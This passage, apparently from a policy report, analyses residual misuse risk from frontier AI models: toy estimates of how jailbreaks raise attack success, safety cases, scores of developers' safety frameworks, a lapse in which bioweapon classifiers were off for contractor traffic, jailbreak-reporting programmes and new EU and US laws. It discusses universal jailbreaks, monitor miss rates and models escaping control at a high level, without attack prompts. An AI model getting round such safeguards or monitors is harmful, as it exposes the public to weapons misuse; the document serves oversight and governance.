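A much simpler calculation is enough to show how the parts fit together. Suppose 100 people a year try to cause some serious harm, and 5% of them get past a model's safeguards. Without the model each has a 1% chance of succeeding, and with its help 3%. The model then adds

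100 × 0.05 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.1 successes a year,

or one every ten years on average. There would have been about one success a year anyway. If someone publishes a jailbreak that lets 50% through, the model adds one success a year and the total doubles.

| Situation | Share who get help | Successes the model adds per year |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards work as expected | 5% | 0.1 |
| Public jailbreak, repaired after 30 days | 50% for 30 days, otherwise 5% | 0.17 |
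| Public jailbreak, never repaired | 50% | 1 |
| No safeguards | 100% | 2 |

The 30-day figure assumes that attempts are spread evenly over the year and that an attacker can finish before the repair. Even so, it shows how much of the risk depends on the speed of repair, which pre-release test results don't measure.

Only some of these inputs can be measured. Red-teaming measures how many hours it takes to break the safeguards, but converting those hours into the 5% requires guessing how long real attackers persist. Researchers can estimate the rise from 1% to 3% by giving people harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, with and without the model, but they have to guess how well those tasks predict success with a real weapon. A company can learn its usual repair time only after some failures. The figure of 100 attackers is almost entirely a guess. The Frontier Model Forum describes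 filling such gaps with expert surveys and structured forecasting.

Uncertainty that looks modest in each input becomes large when the inputs are multiplied. Suppose experts can agree only that 20 to 500 people try each year, that 2% to 10% of them get past the safeguards, and that the model raises their chance of success by 0.5 to 5 percentage points. The lowest combination gives 0.002 added successes a year, or one every 500 years, and the highest gives 2.5 a year. Perfect red-teaming would settle only the share who get past the safeguards, and the highest estimate would still be 250 times the lowest.

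Raising the share of people who get through from 5% to 50% multiplies the added risk by ten, whether 20 people try or 500. The increase would be larger if the publicity attracted new attackers, which the published simulation leaves out. The developer can also state what evidence would change its mind. If it accepts up to 0.2 added successes a year, on the central figures it should reconsider once it learns of more than 200 attempts a year or finds that more than 10% get through. An intelligence agency that knew of 300 attempts a year could then tell the company that its assumption was wrong.

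A limit on each model's risk does not limit the total risk, however. Ten models that each add 0.2 successes a year could together add two, if they attract different attackers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers' frameworks mostly judge one risk at a time and often leave out how to combine the risks. They note that in aviation the US regulator, not each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. That seems the better approach here too, because no single developer can see or control the total.

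### Would an explanation help attackers?

A company that says how much its monitor misses in each subject, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, shows attackers where to start. But a good explanation consists largely of figures such as hours, rates and repair times, which help an attacker much less than a description of the method would. AISI would let companies withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends sharing enough to help defenders without giving attackers a roadmap.

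Redaction makes an explanation harder to check. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders can't confirm that a published safety assessment covers the system they are using, or that the test records are complete. An auditor with full access could confirm both, though the public would then have to trust the auditor.

A developer could also measure how much publishing its explanation would help attackers. The example safety case requires red-teamers to have at least as much information about the safeguards as attackers will. So the developer could give the draft explanation to one red team but not to a similar one, and compare how long each takes to break the safeguards. If the informed team is much faster, the developer should cut detail from the draft or strengthen the safeguards, and either way use the faster time in its estimate.

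### False precision

Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical risk score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. The range from 0.002 to 2.5 supports their warning, since a company that published only "0.1" would mislead its readers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes its calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

Collman and colleagues reply that sound engineering requires putting a number on uncertainty, even when the number is a guess. They expect people to say the numbers are wrong, and consider that part of the purpose. They cite NASA, which frequently publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. Their reply is partly persuasive, because a company that releases a model has already acted as if the risk were low enough. If the company writes down a range for the risk, with a reason for each end, people who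 may know better can check that judgement.

Choosing a cautious value for every input does not solve the problem, because the errors multiply. If three inputs are each five times too high, their product is 125 times too high. A developer that did this for every model would alarm people needlessly, and they would learn to ignore its estimates. It is better to show the central estimate and the cautious one side by side.

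### Paperwork in place of safety

A more serious worry is that companies will get good at writing explanations without getting better at preventing harm. Ziosi and colleagues note that safety cases come from mature technical fields and lose value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody thought of, and may leave its readers too confident.

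In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue, and they might favour some companies over others. Westover expects companies to carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

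Much of Westover's concern is about models that might escape human control. Misuse by novices is easier to study, because red-teamers can attack the safeguards and count how often they succeed. But the published example also relies heavily on judgement. Its only evidence that the test requests are representative and that the assumptions behind the uplift estimate are cautious is "expert assessment", so two groups of experts could in good faith reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

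Developers' explanations would be more useful if they included predictions that could turn out wrong. Suppose a developer writes that an expert would need at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and AISI finds one in six hours. Anyone can then see that the explanation has failed, and the developer should have said beforehand what it would do next. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on conditions for withdrawal before the release of Claude Fable 5, they would still have disagreed about Amazon's jailbreak, but they could have argued about whether it met those conditions.

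Companies also have a legal reason to write as little as possible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. A purely voluntary system would therefore tend to produce vague explanations, or none from the companies with the most to hide. A duty that specified what companies must explain would leave them less choice. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes holding advanced AI to the strict liability that usually applies to ultrahazardous activities. This might also weaken the incentive to avoid documenting risks, since the injured party would not have to prove negligence.

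### Small developers and open-weight models

The full safety case needs threat experts, a paid red team and continuous testing, which a small company might not be able to afford. But most small companies' models add little to what an attacker can already do, and a much shorter document is enough for those models. Google DeepMind calls this an inability safety case, because the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A developer needs the full version only when tests show that the model would give substantial help without its safeguards.

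A small company with a dangerous model poses the same risk as a large one with the same model and customers, so size alone is a poor reason for an exemption. Some of the evidence also takes fairly few resources to gather, as FAR.AI's random searches of Grok and Gemini showed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes simpler variants of its safety case, which save effort by making more pessimistic assumptions.

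Open-weight models are a harder problem. If one is as capable as a hosted model, an attacker can use it instead and avoid the hosted model's safeguards, however well the company explains them. The British committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models. Most leading developers are also beyond the reach of UK law, so a duty in one country can't do much about either problem.

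Safeguards can still reduce risk during the months when the best hosted models are ahead of open-weight ones. A developer's explanation should state the model's uplift over the best open-weight alternative as well as over no AI at all. If the uplift over the open-weight alternative is close to zero, the developer can say so and give its evidence. Giving both figures would also make it harder for several companies to excuse weak safeguards by citing one another's models.

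The duty could also apply to open-weight releases, where it matters more. The developer of an open-weight model has to assume that an attacker will remove the safeguards. In the invented example, this assumption raises the number of added successes from 0.1 to two a year. The developer also can't promise to repair or withdraw the model, so its only chance to decide is before release. The committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap.

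### A fixed minimum, or safer training

Some people who accept that safeguards fail would rather regulate the safeguards than ask developers to explain the remaining risk. FAR.AI's minimum standard is the clearest proposal of this kind. A tester can check whether a model meets it without relying on anyone's estimate of the number of terrorists.

But a fixed minimum doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. Suppose it requires safeguards to let through no more than 5% of attackers. At that limit, a model that raises attackers' chance of success from 1% to 3% adds 0.1 successes a year, while one that raises it to 20% adds 0.95, yet both pass. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research group GovAI, would make the requirements stricter as uplift rises. It also asks for results on shared benchmarks, including false positives,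 and for a separate judgement on each version of a product, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. That would make explanations from different companies much easier to compare. A minimum standard works well with a duty to explain, because the standard removes the worst safeguards and developers then have to explain the risk from attackers who get past the rest.

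Ziosi and colleagues raise a more basic objection to relying on safeguards. Safety engineers normally try to design the hazard out first, add guards second, and rely on warnings and instructions last, because guards break and people ignore instructions. A classifier is a guard, while keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data comes closer to designing the hazard out. In the invented example, halving the model's uplift halves the added risk, to 0.05 successes a year, and does the same for the risk during a public jailbreak, which a better classifier might not reduce.

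The evidence on whether filtering training data works is mixed. According to Ziosi and colleagues, emerging research suggests that models can robustly lack knowledge in complex fields such as science and engineering. But filtering is expensive and makes mistakes, a user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, and further training may undo the effect, as AISI's test on protein models suggested. Filtering looks unpromising for cybersecurity because so much of the knowledge is dual use. It seems most worthwhile for narrow parts of biology and chemistry, and above all for open-weight models, which have few other safeguards. A developer that uses it would still have to explain how much dangerous ability the model still has.

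### Staged access and halts

Developers can also release a model to a few trusted users and widen access gradually. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that begins with a small group under strict monitoring, continues with verified companies and then academics, and ends with the public. This limits how many people can try to misuse the model at first, and lets the developer fix problems while few people depend on it. GovAI's report recommends special access for vetted scientists, with extra oversight wherever the company relaxes a restriction.

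However, developers learn little about determined attackers from early stages. If one customer in 100,000 is an attacker, a first stage with 1,000 customers has about a 1% chance of including any, and vetting lowers that chance further. A trial without incidents is good evidence about bugs and false positives but very weak evidence that the safeguards will hold in public. Staged access gives the company time for red-teaming but does not replace it, and the company still has to justify the final step to general release.

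Collman and colleagues would halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. They worry mainly about AI that could cause human extinction, but the principle applies to misuse too. If one success would kill ten million people, then even the lowest estimate in the invented example, 0.002 successes a year, means 20,000 expected deaths a year. No plausible improvement in the estimate would make that acceptable. If each success instead means an expensive but recoverable ransomware attack, a government might tolerate even the highest estimate. A halt therefore makes most sense when the harm is so large that uncertainty about its probability hardly matters.

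Westover wants governments to slow AI development now, arguing that waiting until a safety case fails is like driving at a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. One proposal is to bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. Westover also argues that judging only releases ignores theft, since a thief could run a model that its developer had decided was too dangerous to release. This is a weakness in the published safety case, which assumes that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. An explanation of residual risk should include the chance that someone steals the model. Westover acknowledges that too long a pause could delay the benefits of AI or let an adversary get ahead.

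### Open release with independent testing

The opposite approach is to publish the model's parameters and let anyone test them. Independent researchers could then repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same model without needing the developer's permission. That would answer much of Tang's complaint. Society would also have to become harder to attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* mentions the argument that a model could be safe on balance, even if some people misuse it, because it also strengthens defences. AI that finds and fixes software flaws is one example. The Frontier Model Forum suggests other defences, including better monitoring of wastewater for pathogens and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

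Such defences protect against attackers who use any model, or none. If they halved every attacker's chance of success in the invented example, successful attacks with an unprotected model would fall from three a year to 1.5. That is more than the 1.1 a year with a well-guarded hosted model and no new defences, but less than the two a year during a lasting public jailbreak. The comparison depends on how quickly organisations adopt the defences, and hospitals and water utilities are often slow to update their systems.

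Independent testing is most useful before an open release. If testers find a dangerous ability a week after the release, they can warn people, but the developer can't take the model back. A sensible compromise would give outside testers the complete model for a fixed period before release, with the right to publish their main conclusions. The developer would then have to explain why it released the model despite what they found.

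## What developers disclose and how they treat outside reports

Many leading developers already publish part of such an explanation in a frontier safety framework, a company policy for identifying and managing severe risks from its models. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, in line with commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that all twelve frameworks describe safeguards against misuse and nine include conditions for halting a release. These counts don't show how firmly the companies commit themselves.

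### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the strength of the commitments in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Working at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, they scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and up to 100% for a detailed, firm commitment. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. After one researcher had scored a group, two others checked that the scores were consistent between companies.

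Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind got 20%, xAI (now SpaceXAI) 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring commitment on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would have got 51%, so companies could apparently do much better by adopting commitments that others have already made. The 51% is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favors scores that the researchers happened to set generously.

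To judge residual risk, a reader needs to know how much risk the company is willing to accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this, and none stated a limit that combined how bad a harm would be with how likely it was. OpenAI, for example, counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Its definition covers a harm with a one-in-100 chance per year as well as one with a one-in-100,000 chance.

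Readers also need to know how well the safeguards have to work. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None showed convincingly that meeting its own requirements would keep residual risk within its limit.

These low scores partly reflect the state of the science. A limit of 1% means little unless the company specifies the attacks, the number of tries and the judge, and researchers have no agreed way to choose them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for this part of risk management may not exist yet, whereas most AI companies simply haven't adopted risk committees and internal audits, which are long established in other industries. Still, a company could commit to a result on a named test, such as no universal jailbreak within a stated number of expert hours of testing.

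Some commitments weakened during the review. In February 2025 xAI promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards, but by August it had removed that promise. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety cases through red teaming, then changed this to say it may update them "if deemed necessary". Neither company clearly explained its change, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had learned something or wanted more freedom.

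SaferAI has one conflict of interest, which it discloses. It helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. SaferAI also published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it scored G42 too generously.

### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026. Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. It then gave the evidence to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

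Panel members graded only the subjects they knew well, and each decided how to weigh the evidence. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The table gives the results for the two subjects closest to residual risk.

| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
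| xAI | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The risk assessment grade covers tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing and bug bounties. Even the leaders lost marks, because no company had run trials with human participants to measure how much its flagship model would help someone cause harm, and hardly any had let independent experts review their safety evaluations. The lack of trials matters a great deal for residual risk, because a company without them has to infer how much the model would help from indirect evidence, such as its scores on biology questions.

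The institute concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Panel members also objected that developers allow themselves to relax their requirements if competitors don't apply similar ones. One member thought that Anthropic had undermined frameworks throughout the industry by giving up its promise to pause unilaterally.

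Anthropic defends that change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, and Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining itself at length. But if every company reasons this way, none has a firm reason to pause.

The index and SaferAI's review broadly agree, but they are not independent. For the frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on its evidence, though the panel did the grading. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Small differences in grade probably mean little, since they depend on who graded what and which evidence the graders thought important.

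### Who accepts the remaining risk

SaferAI scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since rewritten. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company must analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. This comes close to the duty to explain residual risk that some people support, but the policy is voluntary.

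Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. If their decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the same risk anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

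The overall ratings are words such as "low" and "very low", with no stated range of probabilities. Anthropic also sets the thresholds against which it judges its models, and can change them. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The new definition may well be better, but Anthropic could make such changes easier to judge by assessing its models under both the old and new definitions for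 at least one report.

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework makes fairly clear who accepts the risk, but it doesn't define "sufficiently" numerically. In May 2026 OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* that relates its practices to new legal requirements, and it still uses the *Preparedness Framework*.

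Google DeepMind's position is harder to establish. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for models that would add to expected harm from weapons "at severe scale", as METR quotes it, but does not define "severe". The previous version named three internal councils responsible for decisions, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that it was still unclear which internal body could stop a release independently of the executives.

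System cards contain more figures than the frameworks do, such as the recall of OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6, but readers can't tell from such a figure alone how much risk remains.

Outside reviewers could test a company's reasoning even where its public report omits important evidence. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to check the section of its February 2026 Risk Report that argued that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the section did not adequately support that claim. The section was not about jailbreaks, but a similar review could examine a company's claims about them.

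Anthropic's current policy requires outside reviewers to protect confidential information but otherwise lets them publish what they like, including criticism of the company. This is an improvement, since none of the twelve frameworks SaferAI scored promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. However, Anthropic must commission a review only when a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but according to The Next Web it had not done so for the August report.

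### Eleven months without a classifier

These documents don't show whether a company follows them. Anthropic had the highest score in SaferAI's review and one of the best grades from the panel, yet for eleven months it failed to apply one of its main safeguards to a large group of users. The Next Web's account of the failure is based on Anthropic's own August report.

Anthropic employs outside vendors whose workers talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on these conversations. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so reviewers never saw the exchanges. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

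Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

This is reassuring if Sonnet 5 recognises most harmful conversations. Anthropic could check by counting how many of the harmful red-teaming conversations Sonnet 5 flagged, since the company knows where to find them.

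The February Risk Report did not cover the contractor platforms. Anthropic has now raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low. A careful reader of the February report could have criticised its reasoning but could not have discovered that the classifiers were missing. Anthropic found and disclosed the problem, and said the discovery made it more likely that it has other such problems it doesn't know about. A competitor that had the same gap but never looked for it, or never told anyone, would have avoided the bad publicity.

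A company may also score too low because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, its practices may be better than those it publishes. The Future of Life Institute's survey lets companies describe such practices, but it relies on their word. An auditor with access to a company's systems could catch errors in both directions. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside check about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its main procedures. Checking that the classifiers are running on every kind of traffic would be at least as useful.

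### What happens to a jailbreak report

Barton-Cooper, as an independent researcher, and Gleave, through FAR.AI, have both found jailbreaks and tried to report them to the companies concerned. In August 2026 they wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any definite route for such reports.

For weapons-related jailbreaks, that route is a bug bounty. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company then grades the jailbreak against criteria the researcher hasn't seen. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its express consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's terms state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

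Companies have a good reason for some secrecy, since a published jailbreak can help attackers until the developer fixes it. That reason is much weaker once the fix works, and it doesn't justify hiding that a jailbreak existed. The agreements are also unclear about whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the terms protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

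Such terms probably put off some of the people best able to help. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement to tell an organisation about its faults. Researchers who refuse to sign can keep quiet or publish the jailbreak on social media, where attackers can read it too. Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher with no legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak may sell it on a black market. Testing a model without permission also breaks the developers' usage policies, and the legal protection companies offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

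Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 differently. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement, publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic set up the programme, which pays nothing, after the government forced Fable 5 offline, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to that pressure. A jailbreak for biological weapons may be more dangerous to publish, which could justify a longer delay, but it's hard to see why that risk should justify permanent silence about a flaw that no longer exists.

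Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, which cover more traditional problems such as access to other people's accounts. However, the Future of Life Institute credits Meta with bug bounties that cover "catastrophic risk factors", so Meta's exclusion may be less clear than the other two.

Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It points users to the reporting buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that a user could mark an answer as unsafe but couldn't describe the method that produced it. They got no acknowledgement. Google also has a separate form for legal complaints, but warns that filling it in doesn't guarantee any action.

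They also dispute Google's premise, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides may be partly right, since a single jailbreak may be quick to fix even if the underlying weakness takes years. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique within three weeks, but AISI kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI's repairs. In either case, a company benefits from hearing about a jailbreak because it can at least look for accounts already using it.

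SpaceXAI tells researchers to report problems with its models to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed that address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply and had no way to know whether anyone had read the report or acted on it. Nine months later, FAR.AI used random search to find universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5's chemistry safeguards. Nobody has published evidence on whether the same weakness was involved.

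Developers listen to FAR.AI, which has good contacts with them, but they also contest its severity ratings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Fear of liability may make companies more reluctant to acknowledge a report.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Software companies once had similar disputes with the people who found flaws in their products. The CERT Coordination Center, which has accepted reports since 1988, helped resolve them. A researcher reports a flaw to the centre, which contacts every affected company and helps them agree how long to keep it secret while they prepare fixes. The centre then publishes an advisory, so no single company can keep the flaw secret for ever.

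Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do the same for jailbreaks. It would check researchers' identities, grade their reports by a common standard with help from outside specialists, and alert all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Once the period of secrecy ended, researchers could describe their work publicly and collect a reward funded by the developers. The organisation would also publish aggregate figures for each model, including the number of jailbreaks found, their severity and how long the developer took to fix them.

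Alerting every affected developer at once matters because attackers can switch models. Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models, and the researcher who found it is allowed to tell only one company. That company fixes it in three days, but the slowest of the other three takes 60 days to discover and fix it, so an attacker can use the jailbreak on at least one model for 60 days. If all four companies are told on the first day and the slowest takes ten days to fix it, that period falls to ten days.

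Published repair times would also help estimate residual risk. The example safety case for a hosted model had to assume an arbitrary repair time of one month, and a clearing house could replace that guess with each company's record. The number of reports would be a poorer guide to risk, because a company that pays well and answers promptly will probably receive more reports than one that ignores researchers, even if its safeguards are stronger. The totals would need to come with some measure of how hard people had looked.

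Jailbreaks would be harder for a clearing house to handle than ordinary software flaws. People can usually fix a software flaw by installing an update, but an update doesn't fix copies of an open-weight model that have already been downloaded. If a jailbreak also works on those copies, its details may never be safe to publish, and the clearing house might have to release only the totals. The clearing house would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and governments would want to steal. If developers fund it, they might gain influence over its grades. Government funding, or fixed contributions that a developer can't withdraw after a bad grade, would reduce that problem.

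In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes that companies could make on their own. Confidentiality agreements would still cover harmful answers and the full text of prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They could also tell governments and other affected companies. Developers would publish their grading criteria and keep their programmes open all year rather than for a month or two at a time. These changes seem fairly easy to make, and Anthropic already allows some of them for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

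In July 2026 a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a first piece of the larger system. This open-source tool sends reports of flaws in AI systems directly into the CERT Coordination Center's process, so researchers can use an established organisation instead of waiting for a new one. The project is at an early stage and can't make developers respond.

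Developers can also warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, which covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to use the agreement heavily and disclose how much they use it. Without that information, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member can't tell whether the others will hear about it.

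## What laws require of developers

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement binds only the companies that chose to join it, and safety frameworks also began as voluntary promises. Legislators have since made some of these commitments compulsory. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have laws in force, and laws in New York and Illinois start to apply on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Developers covered | What they must explain | Who sees the explanation | Maximum penalty |
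|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Providers of models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10²⁵ training operations | How they assess and reduce the risk and, under the code, why what remains is acceptable | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
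| California SB 53 | In force | Mainly companies with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | How they manage catastrophic risk, and what their assessments found | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but "in detail" | The public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
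| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus an independent audit | The public and the state, with redactions | As in New York |

### Europe asks why the risk is acceptable

Article 55 of the EU's *AI Act* (2024) applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which could cause harm on a large scale. Their providers must test them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. The act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

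The Safety and Security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific. Companies sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the act. A signatory defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for people getting around its safeguards. It may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable on these criteria.

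The signatory then sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies that decision in detail. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company might write, for example, that its case depends on novices being unable to find a working jailbreak, and would fail if somebody published one. This is very close to the explanation of residual risk that many researchers want. But the company chooses its own criteria, and the public may see only a summary.

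Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed still has to obey the EU AI Act, but must show in some other way that it does.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million.

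### Three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk, apply safeguards and review whether those safeguards are adequate before a release. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. The law doesn't require them to state how much risk remains or why anyone should accept it, so a company could comply by accurately describing a poor process.

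A company that breaks a promise in its framework violates the law. This gives some legal force to the voluntary commitments of earlier years, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. If California's rule had applied in 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind would probably have had to explain why they weakened their red-teaming commitments.

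The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of the documented misuse. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Expert-level help with a weapon counts only if the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, which excludes Boko Haram's conventional bombs. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The hackers who ran an espionage campaign through Claude reviewed and approved its work, so their campaign might not have counted even if it had caused enough damage.

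The definition is stricter in another respect. A developer can disregard information only if people can already get it in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook, so a competitor's chatbot doesn't count.

New York's law uses nearly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, an office in the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports, and large developers will have to register with it and pay its costs. The act also provides for rulemaking, which may let the state add detail without a new law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version lowered the original fines and dropped a requirement for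 outside audits.

California dropped its audit requirement too. *SB 53*, an analysis of an earlier draft by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes annual audits starting in 2030, a date meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual independent audits from January 2028.

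Lawyers disagree about how well these laws fit together. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a de facto national standard. The second view seems more accurate for now, because a company that meets the strictest version of each duty will mostly comply with all three states' laws.

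The federal government has tried to restrain state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge those that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't repeal any state law or require developers to report or fix jailbreaks. Federal officials can still intervene in individual cases, as they did by using export controls against Claude Fable 5.

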